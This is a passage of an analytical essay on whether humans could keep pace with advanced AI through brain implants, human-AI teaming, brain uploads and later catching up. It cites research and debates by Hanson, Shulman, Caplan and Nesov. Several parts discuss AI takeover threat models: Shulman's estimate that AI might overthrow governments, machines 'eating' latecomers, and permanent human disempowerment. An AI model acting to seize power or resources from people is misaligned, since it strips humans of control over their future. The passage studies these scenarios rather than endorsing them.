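Musk believes the main obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of information a person and a machine can exchange each second. In a September 2026 interview with Chinese state television, which the news site 凤凰网 covered in *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he said that people peak at about 100 bits a second, while computers exchange trillions. He said that for an AI that fast, dealing with a person would be like talking to a tree. He thinks faster communication would also help align AI with people, since a machine can't easily act on wishes that reach it so slowly. He conceded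 that today's implants are still far from what he envisions.

Vinge had looked at the same numbers in 1993. He thought that 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients and might not require very precise electrode placement. Tapping the optic nerve could provide about a million bits a second, but it would require a detailed map of the brain's visual system and an enormous web of exactly placed electrodes. Adding a new channel alongside the existing senses would be harder still, because an adult brain has no circuits to use it. Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos that would develop with the connection in place.

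Yudkowsky and Soares reply that screens already send information from the internet into the brain. They argue in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that the visual cortex takes in words very well, so an implant would have to connect each new fact to everything the person already believes and knows how to do, not just deliver words faster. Nobody knows the "data format" in which brains store beliefs and skills. They also think keyboards, mice and steering wheels are hard to beat for output. Shulman agrees that human thinking speed is a tighter limit than communication, and adds that an AI that wanted to help would understand ordinary speech perfectly well.

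Research on the speed of thought supports the critics. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimated that people's behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, talking, playing a fast video game or memorising a pack of cards. The senses take in about a billion bits a second. The brain discards nearly all of that before reaching a decision, so it would also discard most of what a wider channel into the head delivered. Zheng and Meister suggest that a telephone would serve Musk as well as a brain implant.

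Speech implants don't get around this limit. In Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again*, one of the researchers says they decode signals that come "after a thought has happened", when the person has chosen the words and how to move the muscles. Harrell's 56 words a minute come to about 5 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's way of counting.

Supporters can answer that delay and effort matter as well as the number of bits. Buterin hoped that an interface would shorten each exchange with a computer from seconds to milliseconds and make it less tiring to ask for a fact or a suggestion. People consult a machine far less often than they could, because each time they have to stop, find the words and read the answer. Hardware that fast may be feasible. Paradromics' *Clinical Study*, a page from another implant company, lists more than 200 bits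 a second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds. Those tests must have been done on animals, because they ran for over ten months after implantation and the company's first long-term human user received her device only in June 2026. The brain is slower, since a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light.

An implant might also pick up thoughts earlier. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that it had found distinct patterns in its first user's brain for attempted and imagined speech. Its chief executive, Matt Angle, described the device as a "conduit between human intention and AI" and expects users to query and control AI models more effectively than other people can. However, imagined speech still arrives one word at a time. A device that picked up half-formed ideas would answer the critics much better, but nobody has built one.

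How much an ideal interface could help depends on how much of their time people spend reading and typing. Suppose an engineer who works with AI spends a tenth of her day on these and the rest thinking. An implant that eliminated the reading and typing would make her about 11% faster. If they took up half her day, it would make her twice as fast. To become ten times as fast, she would have to be spending 90% of her day on them now, and few people who do difficult work spend that much. Buterin's argument therefore holds only if constant contact with a machine would change how she thinks, and not just save her time.

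Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, puts the objection in a more general form. The brain has a maximum processing rate, and information can't flow between the brain and a device faster than that, because the brain has to handle everything that passes. So the device can add any amount of processing, but the part of a decision that the person makes has a fixed limit.

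This model has no data behind it, and it assumes that whatever makes a decision truly the person's own must happen in their brain. Someone who regards the device as part of herself would reject that assumption. Kitamura would get past the ceiling by adding living brain tissue grown from stem cells, which risks turning the patient into somebody else.

### Whether the person adds anything to the AI

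If the brain is the slow part of a pairing between a person and an AI, the AI might do just as well without it. Erler and Müller distinguish between improving someone's abilities and doing the work for her. A calculator gives its user the right answer to a long multiplication but doesn't improve her arithmetic. An AI that does someone's thinking may likewise give her excellent answers while leaving her abilities unchanged. She stays level with other AIs only if she and her AI do better together than the AI would alone.

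*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most were about decisions such as spotting fake reviews or diagnosing disease. People with AI's help did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

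Adding the AI to people who were better than it at a task improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but adding people to an AI that was better than them made its results worse by 0.54. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The AI systems in these experiments were far weaker than today's, and as AI improves, adding people makes the result worse on more and more tasks.

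A sensible person could make a good machine's results worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 diagnoses right, and a doctor overrules ten of them. If she picks those ten at random, she will overrule about nine correct diagnoses. To break even, she has to find at least five of the AI's ten mistakes and replace each with the right answer. She can do that only if she knows something the AI doesn't, or can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

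Trials with doctors have come out much as this would predict. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half the doctors use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial by many of the same researchers, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients after the diagnosis. Those who used GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those who didn't, but no better than GPT-4 by itself.

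Members of the public lose even more. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the same descriptions directly named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted those models named one less than 35% of the time, and did no better than people who used whatever sources they liked.

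Much got lost between person and machine, but this supports Musk less than it first appears to, because a faster connection wouldn't tell users which symptoms mattered. They often left out important ones, or got a good suggestion and didn't follow it.

Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. In 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, organised a match in which he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but with them they drew 3–3, because the computers prevented errors that Kasparov would otherwise have exploited. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three ordinary computers and were very good at judging which program to trust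 in each position. Kasparov thought their method had overcome both greater chess skill and greater computing power.

That tournament, often cited as proof that humans and machines belong together, took place when chess programs still had weaknesses that a careful amateur could spot. Programs are now so strong that a player who overrules one nearly always picks a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, almost every game is now a draw.

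*Cyborg Periods*, a post that another commenter on *We have to Upgrade* recommends, generalises from cases like this. In each field, people are at first better than AI, then the two together are better than either alone, and finally AI does best alone. In chess the middle period lasted perhaps fifteen or twenty years. It might last longer where success is harder to measure, or where the human partner knows things nobody has written down. But this period is a poor basis for permanent parity, and an implant would extend it only if the person still had something to contribute.

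People may also stay in the partnership for reasons other than performance. The right treatment depends partly on what the patient wants, so a doctor who knows the patient's wishes contributes something even if she never improves a diagnosis. This is a good reason to leave decisions with people, but it doesn't make them as able as the machines that advise them.

### Smarter people before superintelligence

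Enhancement could be very useful even if nobody stays level for long. How things go after superintelligence arrives may depend on a few decisions that people make beforehand, such as whether to train a particular system or whether to believe an argument that it is safe. Being slightly more likely to notice a mistake in that argument would be valuable even if machines overtook everyone a month later. Shulman, Yudkowsky and Soares see this as the main benefit of enhancement.

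Small gains count for more on this view. A few extra IQ points wouldn't let people match a machine that keeps doubling, but if everyone working on AI safety gained them, an important idea might come sooner. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* argued that perhaps only the top 0.5% of people by intelligence can do such research. On a normal curve, raising everyone's IQ by five points would put about two and a half times as many people above that line.

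The gains would still have to come in time. If Musk's estimate of five years is about right, a child born from a selected embryo will be too young to help when the decisions have to be made. Only methods that work on adults could help by then, and at present those are weak drugs, good sleep and AI advisers. If superintelligence is thirty years away, or if governments hold AI back, embryo selection could contribute too.

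Cleverer people won't necessarily make wiser decisions. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building machines, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers had warned that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself pointed out that humans have millions of years of competitive evolution behind them, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Enhancement would also help people trying to build superintelligence as fast as they can. Its effect on the world's safety would depend on who got it, and on whether extra intelligence helped safety research more than it helped other AI research.

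Shulman mentions one use for a brain interface that doesn't require making anyone smarter. If the leaders of the United States and China signed a treaty on AI, a device that could read their intentions might let each confirm that the other was telling the truth. Today's implants need weeks of practice with a willing patient to decode the words the patient is trying to say. Detecting a lie by a head of state who wants to hide it would be much harder.

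## The case that uploaded humans could be the minds that take off

Drugs, genetic changes and implants leave a person thinking with neurons inside a skull. An upload would run on a computer, so its owner could copy it, speed it up or pause it, much as AI companies can with their models. If uploading worked while purpose-built AI was still well short of human level, the first minds to be copied this way would be human.

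Hanson (2016), whose reasoning about copies Sotala follows, describes such a world in detail in *The Age of Em*. He calls uploads "ems", short for emulations, and guesses that they will arrive within about a century. He assumes that by then purpose-built AI will be less than halfway to human abilities, and that nobody will understand brains well enough to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. The individual uploads are therefore very able people rather than superintelligences, but their number, their speed and the economy they work in take off.

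### How copying drives down wages

Suppose a company uploads a good lawyer whose work is worth $100 an hour, and the computer that runs her costs $10 an hour to rent. The company earns $90 an hour from her, so it makes more copies, eventually a hundred. It doesn't have to train them, because each copy remembers the original's education. Competitors do the same with other lawyers, and the price of legal work falls until an additional copy earns barely more than the computer's rent.

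Hanson thinks this would take about a thousand uploaded people competing for jobs, and about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. Almost all wages would then fall to at most about four times the cost of running a mind, so the lawyer in the example would earn no more than $40 an hour. An uploaded accountant would earn about the same, since an employer who lacks a skill can copy somebody who has it.

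Most uploads could barely pay for their own existence. Hanson doesn't think they would be miserable, because they would live in virtual reality without hunger, illness or dirt, and most would be people who love their work.

Living people couldn't compete at those wages. *Superintelligence 17*, another post from the online discussion series on Bostrom's book, summarises his similar conclusion. Bostrom expects capital to earn all the income, whereas Hanson expects wages' share to rise. Much of this difference comes from how uploads are classified, since an upload that spends its whole wage on renting a computer could count as a worker or as equipment.

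### Speed and growth

Running an upload twice as fast costs about twice as much. Hanson suggests in the book's *Introduction* that this holds for speeds from a million times slower than a living person to a million times faster. He expects the typical upload to run about a thousand times faster, living through almost three years in one human day. Bosses and software engineers would run faster still. At a thousand times human speed, two uploads could hold a meeting without awkward delays only if they were within about 15 kilometres of each other, because signals can't travel faster than light. Most would therefore live in a few dense, hot cities full of computers and cooling pipes.

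Hanson's boldest estimate is that this economy would double about every month. He bases this partly on history. By his figures, the number of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, the number of farmers every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 67-fold with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson admits that this argument relies on a few data points and a poorly understood pattern.

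Hanson's other argument is that factories in his world could make both more machines and more people to run them, while today's factories can make only the machines. A special 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other parts took ten times as long to make, the printer could still copy itself in about five weeks.

An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two of human time before something even stranger replaced it. A typical upload would experience that time as a thousand years or more.

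### A thousand people, copied billions of times

An employer who can copy anyone will copy the best worker available. Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, about one in eight million of those alive today, and compares their ability and drive to those of Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. If there were a trillion uploads, each of the thousand would have about a billion copies. Minds that began as human would run the economy, but almost all humans would have been left behind.

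Uploading everybody wouldn't change this much. An upload that nobody wanted to hire would have to pay for its own computer, and the cheapest way to do that is to run slowly. Running at a thousandth of human speed would cost about a thousandth as much as running at human speed, but the upload would experience less than nine hours in a calendar year.

Hanson expects living people to become something like retirees. They own everything at the start, so they could live far from the hot cities on income from their land and stocks. Their wealth would grow fast but shrink as a share of the world's total. He advises anyone who wants to survive in such a world to own assets and not depend on wages. This is little help to someone whose only asset is a job. She would lose her income just as other people's stocks began to double in value every month, and would then depend on charity or on a government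 that taxed the owners.

Hanson acknowledges how unequal this would be. He argues that the gains from farming were shared more widely than those from becoming human, when all but one subspecies died out, and that the gains from industry were shared more widely still. Uploading would break this trend. Most people would become richer but have much less influence on the world than before.

### Groups of copies that accept deletion

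Hanson's uploads often make short-lived copies of themselves, which might work for a few hours and then end or retire to a very slow speed. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what he calls superorganisms, groups whose members all accept deletion for the sake of shared aims.

The simplest advantage is that nobody has to work tired. The group saves a programmer's mind when she is working at her best, starts a fresh copy for every task, and deletes the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for jobs that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the group could save a new version after she had read the background material, and copy that.

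Experiments on copies, which Sotala also suggested, could bring larger gains. The group could teach a million copies of one person in different ways, or change the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. Most of the software changes would damage the mind. Uploads who cared about their own survival would refuse to take part, but a superorganism would delete the failed copies and continue. Human-derived minds might get past the limits Hanson assumes this way, and become more intelligent than any living person.

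Copies from one saved mind also start with the same loyalties. A superorganism could test one copy exhaustively, then staff a whole department or police force with others from the same file. It could prevent value drift, the gradual change in what a mind cares about, by replacing each copy after a short time.

Some people might agree to this. Shulman points out that some think a person survives as long as their psychology continues, however that comes about. To them, replacing an upload with a copy made the night before might be no worse than waking after a party with no memory of it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Very few people would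 need to agree, because those who did could be copied any number of times.

Low wages would give such a group a decisive advantage over ordinary uploads. Suppose a computer costs $10 an hour, and an ordinary upload earns just enough to rent it. A superorganism that gets three times as much work out of the same computer can afford up to $30. As it expands, it bids up the rent until the ordinary upload can no longer afford to run. Today, people who lose out to a more efficient firm can usually find other work that pays enough to live on, but they couldn't in an economy where everyone already earns only just enough to exist.

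A superorganism would have other advantages over ordinary organisations. Its members could agree to limit how many copies they made, to keep their wages from collapsing, and they would have no reason to steal its secrets. A government could ban such groups, but a country that allowed them might grow fast enough to overpower one that banned them.

Shulman also imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own population. For ordinary people, that means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would be much more willing to strike, because it could replace its lost members on newly built computers and would see their loss as no worse than a normal day's deletions.

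He thinks that only some form of global government could stop superorganisms from taking over. Superorganisms might also make such a government easier to set up, since each side of a treaty could send trusted copies to inspect the other. The same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

Shulman only sketches his argument, and he says little about the drawbacks of relying on copies of one mind. If the original misjudges a risk, a million copies will misjudge it too. Hanson expects successful teams to mix different ways of thinking, and he worries that groups of copies would favour their own members, even when choosing experts. A superorganism could recruit several different people to avoid these problems, but it would then have to ensure that they all shared its aims.

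### Whom to upload first

If a few minds may soon be copied billions of times, it matters a great deal who is uploaded. Hanson expects companies to begin with people at the peak of their careers, who can start earning at once, and later to choose younger people, who are better at learning new jobs. Shulman would rather select early uploads for good character, test them carefully and encourage their better qualities before competition takes over. He thinks the best candidates would probably be chosen for some mixture of productivity, values and beliefs about personal identity.

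Early volunteers would also have to let somebody cut up their brains. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* saw the appeal of being among the first uploads and helping to shape the future, but had "a general heuristic against getting my brain sliced up into tiny pieces". Many healthy people with successful careers would probably agree. That leaves people who are already dying and people who are sure that the upload would be them. The second group is also the most likely to accept deletion later, so the choice of volunteers might favour superorganisms from the start.

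Good character may be hard to judge in advance, too. Someone who has been kind and honest for fifty years has never had a million copies of herself, or run fast enough to think for a thousand years between elections. Developers could start by running a single upload slowly and watching how it behaved, but a company that feared falling behind its rivals would have a strong reason to skip this.

### Caplan's criticism

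Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, published ten criticisms of the book on the website Econlib in 2016. He was willing to suppose that uploading worked, but he disputed most of what Hanson thought would follow.

Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". Factories need land, minerals and permits, and even the most permissive countries have plenty of regulations. If uploads were bad at any crucial task, the whole economy would have to wait for living people to do it. He said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

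Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry. He argued that obstacles delayed those changes but didn't prevent them, and that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles to an upload economy might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not just a few. He could believe in a 1% chance of uploads within a century, but he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that, if uploads arrived, the world economy would start doubling every month.

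Caplan is right that three past eras and a 3D printer are weak evidence for any particular growth rate. But he is far too confident in his own number, because a list of bottlenecks shows that growth would be slower than Hanson expects, but not how much slower. Most of Hanson's scenario doesn't depend on the economy doubling every month. If it doubled every two years, copying would still push wages down to the cost of a computer, and employers would still copy only a few people, though everyone else would have longer to prepare.

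Caplan also asked why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. If they did, Hanson couldn't learn much about uploads by studying ordinary people. Hanson replied that people in the past differed from us too. Around 1820 to 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. Caplan's argument is stronger, because those averages describe whole populations, whereas an employer who can pick one person in eight million can find somebody very unusual.

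They also disagreed about coercion. Hanson thinks pain is a poor way to motivate creative work. Caplan replied that this is true only of workers who can quit, and pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly and well under threat of death. If Caplan is right, the minds that take off might be derived from humans but owned by someone else, who would get most of the benefit.

Caplan estimated that only about 2% of the book is about living people. He objected to calling them "marginalized", because on Hanson's account they would be very rich and own much of the economy. But he doubted that they could keep their property for long. He calculated that if each generation of uploads had even a 0.5% chance of seizing it, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be about 40%.

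The chance that at least one of n generations does so is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, so Caplan's figure requires about 100 generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, uploads would go through about 40 generations of 25 years each in a year, which gives 18%. That is still alarming, but Caplan chose the 0.5% only as an illustration. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan thought that uploads selected for docility would be no serious threat.

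### Whether work on uploading would speed up AI

Research meant to make uploads come first could accidentally help AI developers. To emulate a brain, researchers have to find out how its cells process signals and learn from experience. An AI developer could use just one of these discoveries as soon as it was published, while an upload would need nearly all of them. Brain research might therefore produce brain-inspired AI before any uploads. Bostrom discussed this danger in *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky and Soares have the same worry about enhancement research.

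The danger depends on which part of the work speeds up. Hanson says uploading needs three technologies: cheap enough computers, good enough brain scans, and accurate models of brain cells. Uploads could arrive suddenly and benefit only a few if the cell models came last, whereas if computers came last, everyone would see uploads coming and more people could take part. So he recommends speeding up work on cell models. But a model of how brain cells learn is probably what AI developers would most want, and cheaper computers would help AI directly. Better scanning may be the safest of the three to speed up, although a detailed wiring diagram could also give AI developers ideas.

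AI researchers have so far borrowed only a little from the brain. Biology inspired the original idea of a neural network and part of the design of convolutional networks, which recognise images. But neuroscience contributed little to backpropagation, the usual method of training a network, or to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A rough estimate from 2026 suggests that spending $100 million on brain emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, a figure that reflects how little AI has borrowed from neuroscience lately and how small the relevant research budgets are compared with those of AI companies. A year of neuroscience would then save AI developers about 11 days. Research on how brains compute costs between $1 billion and $2 billion a year, so $100 million would pay for about 7%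 of a year's work, and 7% of 11 days is about 0.8 days. More extreme assumptions give answers from 0.2 to 4 days.

An average like this can hide a rare but important discovery. Suppose neuroscience has a 20% chance each decade of finding something that brings AI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10% of AI progress, and $100 million would then speed AI up by two to four days on average. In practice, the money would probably make no difference, but there is a small chance it would speed AI up by years. $100 million is also far too little to upload anyone. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 80 days.

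This is still a modest drawback, and the objection has weakened since Bostrom's book came out in 2014, because AI has advanced this far without much help from neuroscience. But that progress also makes uploads much less likely to come first, as they do in Hanson's scenario.

### Hanson's scenario after ten years of AI progress

Hanson expected purpose-built AI to be less than halfway to human abilities by the time uploading arrived. Nobody has yet emulated even a mouse brain, but in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal test, the best AI model already gets more out of its experiments than the best human experts do.

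Hanson based this expectation partly on an estimate, published on Overcoming Bias, that at past rates AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical area of the field. The economy would double about twenty times in three centuries. If uploads arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain before AI reached that level, and an economy that doubled monthly would complete them in ten months. So even in Hanson's scenario, uploads might stay ahead of purpose-built AI for less than a year of human time, though a typical upload would experience that as about 800 years.

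He also thought there were strong reasons to doubt that people would ever know how to "hand-code" software as broadly intelligent as a human. He may have been right, but it turned out not to matter much, because developers train their models on huge amounts of data instead of writing out the rules of thought by hand.

In 2019 Hanson gave a different argument for his scenario, in a post reprinted in *Our Future*. Old technologies often survive beside new ones when people use them for many different purposes. People still walk, build with wood and buy paper books. Mental work is at least as varied, so human minds might be expected to keep much of it for a long time. The great weakness of human minds is their hardware, since brains don't keep improving as chips do. He argued on Overcoming Bias that uploading would remove that weakness, because human minds could then run on the same chips as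 other software.

This argument depends on human minds being the best software for some kinds of work, and worth the cost of running, when uploads arrive, even if uploads don't arrive first. Ten more years of AI progress have made that less likely too, but haven't ruled it out.

In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson still expected a transition lasting about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He placed this transition "sometime in the next few centuries", whereas Musk expects AI to pass human intelligence within five years.

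Much of Hanson's economics would apply just as well to purpose-built AI, which is as easy to copy. Caplan complained in 2016 that Hanson exaggerated the difference between a world of uploads and a world of other AI. But the difference matters to people hoping to keep up. If purpose-built AI takes the jobs first, the minds that multiply won't be human-derived, and the wages of later uploads may not cover the cost of the computers they run on. People might still run unprofitable uploads of themselves or their relatives out of love.

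Uploads could still come first if governments banned purpose-built AI of human level or above but allowed emulation research to continue. The ban would have to last until uploading worked. It would also have to cover any AI built on emulation researchers' discoveries, which would become more useful to anyone who wanted to break the ban as the researchers got closer to a working upload.

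## The case for falling behind and catching up later

Even if purpose-built AI comes first, it could then do much of the work of creating uploads. In his comment on *We have to Upgrade*, Shulman expected advanced AI to develop whole brain emulation quickly, and thought emulation was a relatively promising project for early AI. He also expected uploading to take people much further than implants would, because gradual enhancement could turn uploads into "enormous superintelligent human-derived minds".

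On this view, people don't have to keep up with machines the whole time. Suppose AI passes human level in 2031 and is a thousand times as able as any person by 2036. It then takes some months to finish the scanners and cell models that neuroscientists had been working on, and a dying woman becomes the first upload. She is no cleverer than before, but the engineers enhancing her are now superintelligent, so progress may be much faster than human researchers could manage.

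This order of events also removes the danger that emulation research would bring advanced AI forward, since advanced AI would already exist.

### Surviving the wait

The plan works only if AI wants to help or obeys people who want its help. Shulman didn't take this for granted. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put the chance that AI would overthrow the world's governments at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

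Waiting could be dangerous even if the machines were friendly at first. If they think a thousand times faster than people, they live through five thousand subjective years in five calendar years. A society that fought a ruinous war, or seized its human members' property, once every thousand subjective years would do so about once a calendar year. Shulman saw some hope in this, because people neglect dangers fifty years away but would have a strong reason to set up lasting treaties if the same dangers might arrive this year.

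People might also wait as stored data. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated that a record of the connections in one brain would need about 100 terabytes. A gram of diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros could hold such records for the population of Britain, along with all the world's other data. At that density, the records of everyone alive would fit into less than 150 grams. A working upload would need more than a record of connections, but even with a thousand times as much data per person, the total would fit into less than 150 kilograms.

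An AI that cared only slightly about people could therefore spare the resources to keep them. But a stored mind can't catch up unless it has a computer to run on, and then a much larger one to grow.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) expected people who started late to fare badly. He imagined most of humanity living in comfortable retirement on Earth while a few left for space to turn themselves into superintelligent beings and join machines that had once been companies. Anything that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten", and its matter, energy and useful thoughts would serve somebody else's goals. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to people who "dally too long on slow Earth". A few might slip past to the space beyond the solar system, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds.

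### Three ways the gap could change

Even if nobody eats the latecomers, they may not catch up. Suppose the leading machine is a thousand times as able as the first upload on the day she starts running. If the machine's ability doubles every M years and hers doubles every U years, then after t years the machine is ahead by a factor of:

gap = 1,000 × 2^(t/M − t/U)

If both double every year, the exponent is zero and the machine stays 1,000 times as able as the upload. After ten years, the upload is about 1,000 times as able as she was at the start. This is where the machine began, but by then the machine has reached a million times her starting ability, so she is always ten years behind.

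If the machine doubles every year and she doubles every two years, the gap grows 32-fold each decade and never stops growing.

She could also improve faster than the machine. If she doubled every six months, she would catch up in ten years. This is possible in principle, because she can copy discoveries the machine had to make itself, much as poorer countries can adopt inventions that richer ones paid to develop. But the machine's owners would have to share them, and she would run out of things to copy as she got close.

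If there is a technological ceiling, the upload eventually catches up even if she never improves faster than the machine, and her speed affects only when she does. Suppose no mind can get beyond a million times the human level. The machine reaches this ceiling after ten years. The upload reaches it after twenty years if she doubles every year, and after forty if she doubles every two years.

The table shows how many times as able as the upload the machine would be:

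| Years after the upload starts | Both double every year | Machine doubles every year, upload every two | Both double every year, up to a ceiling of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 32,000 | about 1,000 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 181,000 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 |

In reality, progress would probably slow down near the ceiling, so the machine would keep a small and shrinking lead for some time.

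### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Exponential growth has to end eventually, and technological revolutions can't keep happening every ten years for a million years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said that growth which doubles in four months, then two, then one would soon exhaust itself, after which change would become "relatively glacial".

Sotala cites a physical limit for a one-kilogram computer that is about 10¹⁵ times the higher estimate of what an upload needs, which leaves room for about 50 doublings. At one doubling a year, a mind running on a one-kilogram computer would reach that limit in about 50 years and gain nothing more from better hardware.

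It could then add more matter, but it could spread no faster than light. The volume within reach grows with the cube of the travel time, so doubling that time gives it access to only about eight times as much matter. Exponential growth would soon need far more. The first two columns of the table can therefore describe only a limited period, though that period might last long enough for the leaders to take everything within reach.

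These estimates of the limits may be badly wrong. Even then, Magnus Vinding argues in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, technology could still have limits, and denying any limit is the bolder claim. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that "eternal sentient material life is implausible in any universe". They allow for some exotic escapes, such as moving information into a new universe. Without such an escape, no mind can last forever, so its improvement must eventually end.

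But a limit on technology may not be the same for every mind. Rob Bensinger, who helped Nate Soares write an essay on the long-term future, thinks that people of today's intelligence would soon reach the limits of the technology they could understand and build. He expects a brain the size of Jupiter to go much further, because it could hold millions of complex machines in its working memory and simulate how they would fit together. If he is right, latecomers would have to grow as large as the leaders, as well as learn what they know, to reach the same limit.

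### Nesov's objection from finite resources

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, says he thinks AI will probably let humanity survive and live very well on a small allotment of resources, while AI systems keep nearly everything else. In the long run, he argues, only the amount of matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe constrain a superintelligence. Even if knowledge spreads to everyone, two minds can't both use the same matter, and a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. He concludes that people with a small allotment can't grow to the level of the strongest minds.

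If others first claim a share s of all the resources that anyone could ever reach, and keep it, latecomers can never have more than 1 − s. The others will then always have at least s/(1 − s) times as much, which is nine times as much if s is 90% and about a million times as much if s is 99.9999%. Reaching the same technological ceiling would close the gap in knowledge, but this gap in resources would remain.

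Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are at stake, a figure he takes from Armstrong and Sandberg. They worked out how a civilisation could send out small probes that build copies of themselves from whatever they find on arrival. Launching probes to the entire reachable universe would take about six hours of the sun's energy output.

Faster probes can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away. A forum post, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, puts the number within reach at 116 million for probes travelling at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%.

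The highest figure depends on very efficient engines. To slow a 30-gram payload from 99% of the speed of light, an antimatter rocket would have to weigh about 3 kilograms at launch, but a fission rocket would have to weigh more than Jupiter. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* warns that the assumed engine efficiency may determine whether settling space is feasible at all. If only slow probes work, there is less of space to divide, but the same arithmetic applies to the part they can reach.

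A tiny share of 4 billion galaxies would still be enormous. One millionth of them is 4,000 galaxies. If each galaxy has about 100 billion stars, giving every living person a star would take about one fifty-billionth of the total.

That might be enough for individual people to catch up. Light takes years to travel between stars, so a mind spread over several stars would spend most of its time waiting for its own signals. Nesov himself points out that a mind can gather only so much matter around one star without such delays. If that is about as large as a fast-thinking mind can usefully be, a person with a whole star might match any individual machine. The machines could still outnumber people by billions to one and easily outvote or outfight them. If Nesov's "tiny sliver" were one star for all of humanity, nobody would have enough to match even one of the largest machines.

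Diminishing returns could also help those who fall behind. Thorstad's examples suggest that steady gains in performance require exponentially more computing power. If every tenfold increase in computing adds one step of ability, a mind with a millionth of the leader's computing power is only six steps behind. Whether that is a large disadvantage depends on how much difference each step makes.

### Why early claims could last

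A small lead could decide who gets a galaxy. If two civilisations send identical probes on a billion-year journey and one launches ten years later, its probes arrive ten years after the others are established there.

Better engines could make up for a late start. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, shows that over a distance L, a probe with speed v₂ overtakes one with a lower speed v₁ if it launches no more than this much later:

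L/v₁ − L/v₂

Over a billion light years, a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light can make up for a year's delay by going faster by one part in a billion. But at the technological ceiling, everyone has equally good engines, and going faster takes more resources. If a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy builds probes from a fraction f of its resources and uses the rest to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. They reach 87% of the speed of light when f is one half and 99.5% when f is one tenth, but in the second case there are only a fifth as many of them.

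A poorer group could therefore send a few very fast probes to its favourite galaxies. A richer group that knew about this could do the same and still have resources left over. Sandberg concludes that if each side can see what the other is doing, the richer group takes everything. The poorer group's best chance may be to launch early and in secret, which latecomers can't do.

They might try to take territory by force instead. Sandberg assumes this wouldn't be worthwhile, because the owners could burn their resources before an invader seized them. That threat wouldn't deter an invader that wanted something other than resources.

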